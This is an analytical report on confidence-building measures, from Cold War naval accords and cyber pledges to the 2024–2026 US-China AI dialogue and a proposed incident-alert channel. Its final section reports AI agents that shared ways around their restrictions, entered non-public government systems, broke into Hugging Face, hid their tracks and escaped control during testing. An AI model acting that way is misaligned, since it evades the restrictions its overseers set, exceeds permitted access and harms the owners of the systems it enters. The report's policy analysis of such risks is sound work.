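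Suppose there are 100 calm pairs of rivals, each with a 20% chance of an armed clash over ten years, and 100 tense pairs, each with a 60% chance. If 75 of the calm pairs and 25 of the tense ones adopt a measure that has no effect, clashes should occur in about 30 of the 100 pairs that adopted it and about 50 of the 100 that didn't.

The bias can also hide a real benefit. Bernauer and colleagues expect rivals to sign more measures than other states because frightened rivals have more reason to seek them. Suppose now 75 tense pairs and 25 calm ones sign, and the measure cuts the risk of a clash by a fifth, to 48% for tense pairs and 16% for calm ones. The pairs that signed will have 40 clashes and those that did not will have only 30, so a measure that works will seem to cause conflict.

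| Who signs most | What the measure really does | Clashes per 100 signatory pairs | Clashes per 100 other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm pairs | Nothing | 30 | 50 |
| Tense pairs | Cuts the risk by a fifth | 40 | 30 |

Researchers usually correct for this by comparing calm pairs with calm pairs and tense pairs with tense pairs. With the useless measure, the false benefit then disappears, because calm pairs clash 20% of the time and tense pairs 60%, whether they sign or not. But researchers cannot observe tension directly, so they have to estimate it from things like past wars, trade and military strength.

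If researchers put one pair in five in the wrong group, most of the false benefit returns. Among the pairs they label calm, 23% of those that signed clash, compared with 37% of those that didn't. Among the pairs they label tense, the figures are 43% and 57%. In both groups, the useless measure still seems to reduce the risk of a clash by 14 percentage points, compared with 20 before researchers sorted the pairs by tension. Researchers can therefore control for tension and still mistake its effect for that of a measure.

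Relations can also improve shortly before a signing, as they did between Greece and Turkey before the Athens Declaration. A researcher who credited the declaration with the whole decline in airspace violations between 2022 and 2024 would therefore overstate its effect.

### Regular meetings and lasting ceasefires

Some of the better statistical evidence comes from institutions that are not strictly confidence-building measures. Haftel (2012), in *Regional Economic Institutions and Conflict Mitigation*, examined 25 regional economic organisations from the 1980s and 1990s. Military disputes were less common where an organisation covered a wide range of economic activity and its high-level officials met regularly. Haftel argues that such contact informs governments about each other's interests and resolve, which makes it easier to settle disputes peacefully. The results held after Haftel allowed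 for other explanations, including the possibility that peaceful regions build better organisations.

This supports the idea that regular meetings matter, but members of a trade organisation have money at stake and want the meetings to succeed. The ASEAN Regional Forum holds regular meetings but has no common market. The statistics also compare whole regions, so they cannot show whether the governments that became less aggressive were the ones whose officials met.

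The type of government may also matter. *Managing Rivalries* (Dembinski et al., 2009) argues that democracies rarely fight each other because of the institutions they share. If so, the success of those institutions is a poor guide to what a similar body could do for the United States and China.

Virginia Page Fortna's work on ceasefires is more relevant to hostile states, because the governments she studied had just fought a war. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), she estimated how the risk of renewed fighting changed with the terms of the ceasefire, controlling for how decisively one side had won, how destructive the war had been and how strong the two sides were. Peace lasted longer where the parties had created demilitarised zones, obtained explicit guarantees from outside powers, accepted peacekeepers or set up joint commissions to resolve disputes. In *Peace Time* (2004), she adds that narrow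 ceasefires and agreements limited to arms control do not help keep the peace.

Outside guarantors and peacekeepers are hard to imagine between two great powers, but a joint commission needs only the two parties. Fortna's result for commissions agrees with the naval record, in which the US-Soviet agreement survived crises partly because officers met every year to discuss breaches. It also fits the failure of the 2018 Korean agreement, whose joint military committee never met. Fortna's controls reduce selection bias but cannot remove it, since governments that privately mean to keep the peace may be the most willing to set up a commission.

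The existing statistics support regular contact and standing bodies for handling disputes more than they support written promises. They provide much weaker evidence about individual notices, hotlines and voluntary codes. Ling's test of the Incidents at Sea Agreement partly avoided this problem by studying a single measure between two navies. To test other measures in the same way, researchers would need consistent counts of incidents before and after signing. They would also need counts of uneventful encounters, which governments have less reason to publish.

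## What happened when the same measures were applied to cyber operations?

Cyber operations are attempts to break into a rival's computer networks to spy, steal or cause damage. They are the closest precedent for AI because both fields depend on software that a government can copy and hide, and private companies hold much of the knowledge in both. Victims also struggle to identify their attackers, so a guilty state can deny an attack and victims can blame an innocent one.

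Governments have tried to reduce these dangers with measures adapted from the Cold War. In regional forums and at the United Nations, they mainly agreed to name contact points and exchange information. The United States also made separate deals with Russia in 2013 and China in 2015, both of which were later tested.

### Sixteen measures and no prohibition

The OSCE, whose members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, adopted 11 cyber measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. In 2017 it decided to concentrate on carrying them out. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) covers all 16. Governments agree, for example, to name a contact point, to consult each other when an incident could cause tension, and to meet at least three times a year.

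None of the 16 measures calls for a government to refrain from any operation. Global Partners Digital's *Unpacking the GGE's framework on responsible state behaviour* found the same gap in the confidence-building measures that UN expert groups proposed in 2013 and 2015. The US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972, by contrast, banned specific acts. One likely reason is that governments want to keep spying. "We use cyber against each other for espionage and other things," a former State Department official said in The Daily Beast's *This Hotline Could Keep the U.S. and Russia From Cyberwar*.

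Governments also disagree about what key terms mean. American officials use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computer systems, while Russia's broader definition includes monitoring private citizens' communications. The OSCE states hoped to agree on a common glossary. Serbia led the compilation of more than 2,000 national terms, but the states dropped the goal of common definitions. In 2020, Russia proposed a shared dictionary in the ASEAN Regional Forum. China supported the idea, but Australia and the United States preferred to compare how countries use the terms.

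### What the interface study measured

Pleil's study, which the European think tank interface published in December 2025, compares how governments carry out cyber measures in six international organisations. Pleil used public documents and expert interviews to rate each measure as not implemented, implemented but not widely, widely implemented, or lacking enough data to judge. Pleil rated 11 of the 16 OSCE measures as widely implemented, although the glossary received that rating only for its first phase. Pleil rated four as implemented but not widely and found too little data to judge one.

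The table shows the results for contact points, which many diplomats regard as the basis for everything else.

| Forum | Governments with a contact point | Tests of the contacts | Raising a suspected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE | All but one of 57 | Twice a year, with a good response | Consultation procedure, never used in a real case |
| ASEAN Regional Forum | 20 of 27 in 2024 | Periodic | Consultation procedure, with no record of use |
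| United Nations | About 120 by mid-2025 | Twice a year, with 60–70% answering in 2024 | Agreed steps for sending an inquiry |

The UN directory opened in May 2024 with 92 states and has grown quickly, but a listed contact is useful only if somebody answers. If 120 of the UN's 193 members have a contact and 65% of them reply to a test within the 48 hours allowed, about 78 governments, or 40% of the total, could be expected to answer in time.

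The ASEAN Regional Forum has moved more slowly. It adopted a work plan in 2015 but began to carry it out only in 2018. Each activity needs sponsors from inside and outside ASEAN and approval at several levels, all by consensus. Apart from the directory, the result has been one or two workshops a year, and political disputes have blocked many others. The Forum also has a carefully designed consultation procedure. A state that suspects another of attacking its critical infrastructure can send a notice that assigns no blame, and the other state should acknowledge it within 48 hours. The procedure has no recorded use, despite years of hacking accusations.

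Pleil's scale measures adoption and compliance, so a high grade is not evidence that a measure had an effect. The OSCE consultation procedure rates as widely implemented because governments practised it in exercises in 2024 and 2025. Another OSCE measure, which encourages laws that help police forces cooperate against cybercrime, also receives the top grade, largely because 85% of OSCE states have signed or ratified a cybercrime convention. That convention entered into force in 2004, nine years before the OSCE adopted the measure, and Pleil acknowledges that governments did not make these legal changes to comply with the OSCE measure.

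States have put the OSCE contact points to practical use. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during an incident, and the Czech Republic warned others about attacks on hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. Germany began sharing more information about major incidents in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. These examples suggest that the network is useful against common threats and can keep working during a war between two of its members. But the OSCE secretariat does not track how states use the contacts, so there is no public evidence that a message ever eased suspicion between two governments.

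Pleil argues that such measures also deserve credit for the habit of communication they create. That may be fair, but the benefit is very hard to test. Pleil also notes that no false-flag operation, in which one attacker imitates another, has yet led to an escalating conflict. The escalation that governments feared has therefore been rare with or without the measures.

### The Obama-Xi pledge of 2015

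On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, or "knowingly support" others who did. Private companies could partly check this promise of restraint from the victims' side. Nine months later, security executives and government advisers quoted in Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

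Their main evidence came from FireEye, an American security company that investigates break-ins. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 262 successful intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. American organisations were the victims in 182. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

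However, FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The number was already below 30 in the months just before the agreement, according to McClatchy's *China Ramps Up Hacking Of US High Tech Companies* (2018). Roughly 40 of the total drop of 65 therefore came before the pledge.

Whether the pledge caused the rest depends on how the earlier decline would have continued without it. Suppose intrusions fell from 70 in April 2014 to 30 in August 2015. If they had kept falling by the same number each month, there would have been seven or eight in May 2016, close to what FireEye saw, in which case the pledge changed very little. If they had kept falling by the same percentage each month, there would have been about 19, and the pledge may have prevented most of those. The monthly counts don't show which assumption is right.

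FireEye attributed the decline to several pressures. Xi was centralising China's military hacking units and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private ends. In 2013 FireEye itself had publicly traced years of corporate theft to a Chinese army unit. The US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, just before the decline began, and Washington was preparing economic sanctions in the weeks before the summit. According to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, the sharpest drop came in the summer before the agreement. FireEye suspected that Beijing may have wanted to avoid embarrassing publicity during Xi's visit. Beijing may also have made the promise to avoid sanctions, in which case the threat of sanctions deserves much of the credit.

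The counts may also exaggerate the change. FireEye mainly sees what happens to its customers, and it would count fewer intrusions if attackers got better at hiding them. The company described the remaining threat as smaller but "more focused, calculated, and still successful". Thirteen groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

A detected intrusion did not necessarily break the pledge, which did not ban ordinary espionage. FireEye found hackers collecting files on navigation software, which has both commercial and military uses. An investigator can see that someone copied a file but usually not whether an army or a company later used it. The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors* adds that governments often hire contractors for such work, which makes their own role harder to prove. That role mattered because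 the pledge covered only theft that a government "knowingly" supported.

By 2018 the restraint had weakened. McClatchy reported that FireEye's Mandiant division had seen a surge in espionage against cloud providers, telecommunications companies and law firms. CrowdStrike, another security company, had seen Chinese attempts to break into medical research centres and manufacturers. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said their alleged conduct violated the 2015 commitment. The trade war between the two countries gave Washington a reason to publicise the accusation, but security companies had reported the increase months earlier.

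The pledge probably reinforced a decline that had already begun. It lasted while Beijing wanted good relations and feared sanctions, much as Chinese pilots flew more carefully when their government wanted calm.

### A message to Moscow before the 2016 election

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) describes three cyber measures that the United States and Russia agreed on in June 2013. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical data about malicious software that seemed to come from each other's territory. Officials could ask about serious incidents through the existing Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. A new voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. Pleil dates the end of the wider arrangement to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2014, but the link between the centres still worked two years later.

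On 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, Washington used that link to send a message about election interference. US intelligence agencies had publicly blamed Russia for stealing emails from American political organisations, and several states had found outsiders probing their election systems. According to NBC Philadelphia, the message said, "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace."

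White House staff had debated for weeks whether and how to send the message. The Daily Beast quotes Michael Daniel, then the cybersecurity coordinator, as saying that Moscow replied after a couple of days, asked for more information, and sent nothing further. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later found a longer exchange of eight messages, four from each side, only three of them substantive. After the United States sent more technical details, Russia denied any connection and said it had suffered some of the same activity.

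The line had been set up to clear up misunderstandings, but Washington was not confused about who was responsible and used it to apply pressure, as leaders had sometimes used the older hotline. An official quoted by Lawfare said that the choice of channel "was part of the messaging". The message may have been too unclear to work even as a threat. An intelligence official quoted in emptywheel's *One Day After Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of Red Phone Call* (2016) called it "muddled" and said it gave no clear warning of the consequences. The blog objected to the leak itself, with some reason, since governments will write less frankly if they expect their messages to appear in the press.

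There is some evidence that Russia held back. Daniel reported in written testimony to the Senate, *U.S. Response to Russian Interference in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Elections* (2018), that officials detected no significant malicious cyber activity on election day. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that Russia could have done more and chose not to. This suggested to her that American deterrence "had some effect", though she could not be certain.

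But the message over the cyber line was only one of several warnings. Obama had confronted Putin in person eight weeks earlier, on 5 September, and on 7 October Rice had handed the Russian ambassador a written message threatening severe economic consequences. Rice thought the warning had already been delivered in September, and that the cyber line message was mainly a response to Russia's complaint that Washington was not using official channels. Russia may also never have planned to attack the vote count, since Daniel's team had concluded that secretly changing the result was not feasible.

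Other Russian activity continued, including operations against state and local election systems that lasted until at least 2017, according to C4ISRNET's *State election offices made for an easy target for Russian hackers*. Daniel said the White House had focused on election infrastructure because it did not yet understand the full scale of Russia's social media campaign. The message therefore did little about that campaign, which was still reaching voters.

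### Which obstacles AI shares

The difficulty of verification carries over to AI most directly. Pleil explains that inspectors could not count a state's cyber weapons, because software can be copied in seconds and governments have no agreed definition of a cyber weapon. Some attackers use only the legitimate tools already installed on a victim's computers. A search thorough enough to find hidden capabilities would also expose the host's weaknesses, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control. Inspectors could learn little from budgets, since defenders and attackers buy many of the same tools. AI models are also easy to copy and useful to both companies and armies, but building a leading model requires large data centres, which are much easier to see than a team of hackers.

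Some promises about AI would also be harder to check. FireEye could test China's 2015 pledge because the break-ins happened on its customers' networks. A promise not to steal a rival's models could be checked in a similar way, since the victim could look for intruders. But if an AI company skips a safety test or loses control of a model inside its own laboratory, there may be no evidence abroad. Checking a promise to test one's own models carefully would therefore require some other source of information.

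Private companies made the 2015 pledge more useful by supplying that information. Yet Global Partners Digital notes that the UN measures gave companies no clear role, even though companies do much of the work of finding threats. Leaving companies without a clear role would matter more for AI, because an accident would probably happen inside a company.

Attribution could be easier in some AI cases. A state that suspects a rival of a cyberattack has to accuse it, may have to reveal how it knows, and can expect a denial. This probably helps explain why the consultation procedures have gone unused. When a developer's own model fails, the developer usually knows the model is its own, and its government can send a warning without accusing anyone. Attribution becomes hard again if an AI agent attacks from rented servers, or if criminals misuse a model that anyone can download.

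Slow communication is a common problem. In 2017 the WannaCry malware spread to more than 200,000 computers in 156 countries within hours. The ASEAN Regional Forum's consultation procedure allows two days just to acknowledge a message, and the White House spent weeks preparing its warning in 2016. An AI system that copied itself across networks could spread far before officials had agreed on a message.

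The most important difference is whether the harm is deliberate. Contact points could do little about cyber operations that a government had ordered and wanted to keep secret. A warning line has a better chance with AI accidents than with espionage, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose control of an AI system. An AI race is more like the commercial cyber theft of 2015, because each government expects to gain from the conduct it would have to give up.

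## What have rival states agreed about AI so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said the two countries had further agreed that humans must be involved in major military action. None of these commitments is binding, and the two governments have published very little about how they will work.

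### The proposals of 2021

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed adapting confidence-building measures to AI in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), nearly two years before ChatGPT. They focused on military AI rather than general-purpose models. An army that fears falling behind may cut testing short and field an unreliable system, and its rival may then do the same. AI could also speed up combat until commanders handed control to machines, and the machines might escalate a minor accident before anyone could intervene.

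The most concrete example involves uncrewed vehicles in disputed areas. A human sailor can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". No machine could do this in 2021, so an autonomous boat would have kept following its programming even after events had made that dangerous. Today's models interpret loosely worded orders much better, but commanders still cannot foresee every situation a boat will meet.

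Horowitz and Scharre suggested a version of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement for autonomous vehicles, more openness about how armies test AI, and strict human control over nuclear launches. They also warned that rules for new weapons tend to become outdated. Around 1900, governments foresaw some of the dangers of aircraft and poison gas, but their rules often did not fit the weapons that armies eventually built.

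### Declarations without one rival or the other

In February 2023, the United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it pledge to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, China and Russia had not endorsed it, and most of the 58 states that had were countries the United States was unlikely to fight.

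That same month, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on military AI, which brought in more rivals at first. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a very general call to action in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more specific blueprint, but China did not, though it sent delegates. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

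| Text | Main content | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | General support for responsible military AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US political declaration, 2023 | Testing, training and off-switches for military AI | Endorsed | Did not |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Shared concern about frontier AI risks | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More specific principles for military AI | Endorsed | Did not |
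| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and ethical AI | Did not | Endorsed |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Practical steps for military AI | Did not | Did not |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing and incident alerts | Did not | Did not |

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 resembles the US-China channel because its signatories promise to alert each other to serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories accepted outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. The governments with the most advanced AI industries did not sign, but some of the companies whose staff would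 probably notice an accident first did.

China and the United States seem to have stayed out of these texts for different reasons. China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, so it has little reason to endorse a declaration drafted in Washington. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

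### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks in California the previous November. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its officials had protested against American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two governments announced no second round before Biden left office.

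In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted by Lonergan. China's summary of the meeting included the same commitment. Horowitz and Scharre had proposed something similar nearly four years earlier.

The Lima promise of human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" that decision. The Seoul blueprint, which China declined to endorse two months before Lima, used the same words. If an AI system misread satellite data and reported an incoming attack, a president who launched missiles in response would have kept the Lima promise. The broader wording would have covered this case, which is close to the false alarm that worries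 Xiao.

### An AI dialogue announced twice

The Trump administration took up AI during the president's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Bessent said the United States and China had agreed to open a direct dialogue on AI safety but did not explain how it would work, according to *For Trump in China, a tonal shift yields few results* (2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, argued that the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. Specialists in a Stanford DigiChina forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

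When Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the proposal, and the Chinese side had not said by the next day whether it accepted, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

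China's Commerce Ministry confirmed on 24 September that China and the United States had held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already discussed AI in Geneva, so this was the first dialogue only under the trade arrangement. Including AI in the trade talks has advantages because the talks are frequent and He and Bessent can reach their presidents. But neither man runs an AI laboratory or an army, and trade negotiators can easily use one subject as a bargaining chip for another.

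Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House described the result in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own account on 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
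|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the first row does not mean that the American text covers only future systems. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two countries had agreed to use the term, though the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless today, but it could matter if officials ever argue about whether an ordinary model counts, since researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human.

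The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, includes a joint effort to "prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and a statement that AI "must be kept under human control". The passage the White House published on the dialogue and channel includes neither.

The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to a Chinese foreign ministry statement reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum could be the more important text for military AI, because the armed forces would probably hear about a drone collision before the Treasury did.

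### What counts as an incident

Berkowitz noted on 26 September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not say who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments may have settled some of this in private, and they need not publish every detail. But companies need to be told which incidents to report to their governments.

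Officials and state media have differed in describing which events would lead to an alert. The American proposal of 20 September concerned incidents affecting national security. Bessent later spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. A Chinese commentary wrote of models that get out of control or escape. If a criminal gang used an American model to attack Chinese hospitals, the attack would fit Bessent's description and perhaps the national-security one, but probably not the Chinese one, because the model would have done what the gang told it to do. The OpenAI agent's reported escape during testing fits the Chinese description best. It isn't clear whether a similar escape would now lead to an alert, particularly if engineers contained it within hours.

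The fullest public description of the unfinished work is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television. People involved in the Chinese side of the talks told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary recommended that they agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what information to share.

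Yuyuan Tantian also called for rules on what to do when a government fails to report. American officials have not publicly called for such rules, and Beijing has resisted similar reporting and monitoring in the South China Sea. A state-linked commentary is weaker evidence than a negotiating position, but Yuyuan Tantian is unlikely to have published the demand if officials strongly opposed it.

Even the responsible office on the Chinese side is hard to identify. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the competent Chinese department and did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*

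### Shenzhen, and a dialogue that may not have met

Relations over technology got worse before Trump and Xi met again in November. He Lifeng and Bessent spoke by video on 6 November, and the Chinese summary in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) records China's "serious concern" about new American restrictions but does not mention AI.

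Four days later, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming summit would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

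Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. They were friendly in public, but their disputes over chips and export controls remained open (Ng, 2026: *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in more than one way.

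Bessent said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would include a recommendation to strike a single truck. But in the same answer, he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Under this narrower version, a drone could fire on its own in a border skirmish without breaking the agreement. Horowitz and Scharre were most worried about small encounters of that kind.

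"Involved" is also a weak word. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour is involved, but probably isn't judging any of them carefully. A stricter promise would have specified who must decide and how much time and information they must have.

The Chinese side described the understanding in more general terms. According to a Caixin headline about the Shenzhen meeting, Xi's position was that China and the United States should ensure that AI always remains under human control. This wording resembles the Chinese account of the September summit and is broad enough to cover a laboratory accident as well as a missile. It does not mention military operations, so Bessent's account is better evidence that the leaders discussed them.

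It is unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place. Reuters' account of Bessent's interview contains nothing about a separate session or an exchange on testing. On 24 November, five days after the summit, the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the session as set for November. Officials may have met without announcing it, the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or they may have missed the date. The only AI result Bessent reported from the trip concerned military decisions, so the detailed questions left over from September were probably still open at the end of the month. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

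### What each side wants from the talks

Bessent presents the AI talks as a limited tool for managing danger between competitors. In the New York speech, he said the United States and China "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. After Shenzhen, he argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Washington wants warnings from a country whose AI models it treats as a threat. That is a normal position for a government negotiating confidence-building measures. The US and Soviet navies were adversaries when their governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972.

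Lonergan likewise expects the dialogue and channel to lower the risk of accidental escalation at best, without changing the balance of AI power. Lonergan adds that China sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. The two governments might therefore disagree about what counts as abuse. For example, Beijing might regard an American chatbot's criticism of the party as a security problem, while Washington would see it as free speech.

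Chinese officials have linked the AI talks with the United States to larger aims. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue the dialogue, which he described as part of a relationship of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. He also called for the UN to have the central role in AI governance, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to govern AI together and should discuss rules that could apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

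Beijing benefits from the dialogue even if nobody ever sends an alert, because sitting down with Washington to govern AI confirms China's standing as an equal. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News that regular contact between officials could make the present stability less dependent on the two presidents. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, considers the channel a good first step, but one that operates only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and sees an idea that has become American policy as an obstacle.

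If the talks are part of the general relationship, as the Chinese view holds, Beijing can suspend them whenever relations worsen, as it did with the maritime safety talks in 2022. So far it has not done so over chips. Two days after the new restrictions, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. A dispute over Taiwan would be a harder test, and the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027.

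### Little to comply with yet

The two governments have fully adopted the nuclear promise, since it is a single sentence. They have held at least one session on AI under the new arrangement, in September 2026. They have made less progress on the incident channel, because agreeing to set up a link is easier than naming the people who will answer it, as India and China found with their hotline.

Nobody outside the two governments knows what the channel requires, so compliance is impossible to judge. If an American company lost control of a model and the US government said nothing, China could complain but could not point to a rule that the US had broken. The claimants in the South China Sea had the same problem with their undefined promise of self-restraint. The nuclear promise is clearer but harder to check. Neither government will let the other examine the systems it would use to order a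 launch, so a breach might become visible only in a war.

The agreement between the United States and China on human control over nuclear weapons shows little sign of any effect so far. The United States had already promised such control in broader terms in 2022, and the Pentagon has required human judgement over the use of force since 2012. China has shown no public sign of wanting to automate a launch. Both governments therefore probably promised what they already intended to do. The promises might still matter later if a general who wanted to hand more decisions to machines had to explain why the country was breaking its president's promise.

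The agreements have not slowed the competition either. Trump accepted the channel while saying he was reluctant to add guardrails, and his administration tightened chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The agreements never covered chip controls, so this did not breach them. But it means that each government has given up almost nothing to make its AI promises, and a hostile government would have made them just as readily. According to costly signaling theory, such promises should do little to reassure anyone.

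A government that alerted a rival to a serious failure in one of its own models would embarrass a leading company, reveal something about its technology and admit that it had lost control. A government that wanted only the prestige of the dialogue would have good reason to stay silent, so the first honest alert would be much stronger evidence of good faith than the texts of 2024 and 2026.

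## Could an incident alert line and joint drills reduce AI accidents?

Officials can share over the US-China AI incident channel only what they know, and a company will usually know first. Three accidents in 2026, all involving OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, suggest what the channel would have to handle. That spring, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German software wiki and posted about 18,000 times, sharing ways around their restrictions, according to *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, EconoTimes reports. In July, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and covered their tracks, the breach that Xiao described as an escape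 during testing.

### What would count

The most detailed public design for the line comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

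This threshold would exclude the German wiki and perhaps the Hugging Face breach, although both were low-harm warnings of something worse. But a much lower threshold would produce too many alerts. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), a commentary on a Chinese business site, cites a British research centre that recorded 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026. An officer who received that many alerts, about ten a day, would soon stop reading them closely.

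Separate channels for urgent alerts and regular reports on near misses would solve this. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, likewise separates alerts from routine exchanges and from joint reviews after an incident.

The governments must also agree on who decides whether an incident is serious. According to Huxiu, they had not settled this in September, and Beijing did not want one side to set the threshold alone. Facts that an engineer can check would be harder to dispute than a phrase like "serious national security threat". For accidents, the test could consist of three questions. Is the AI system running on computers that its operator does not control? Are any of those computers in the other country? Has the operator lost the ability to shut the system down? A company could answer these within minutes. Criminal misuse would need a separate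 test, such as credible evidence of a planned attack on the other country's hospitals or power grid.

### Who sends and who answers
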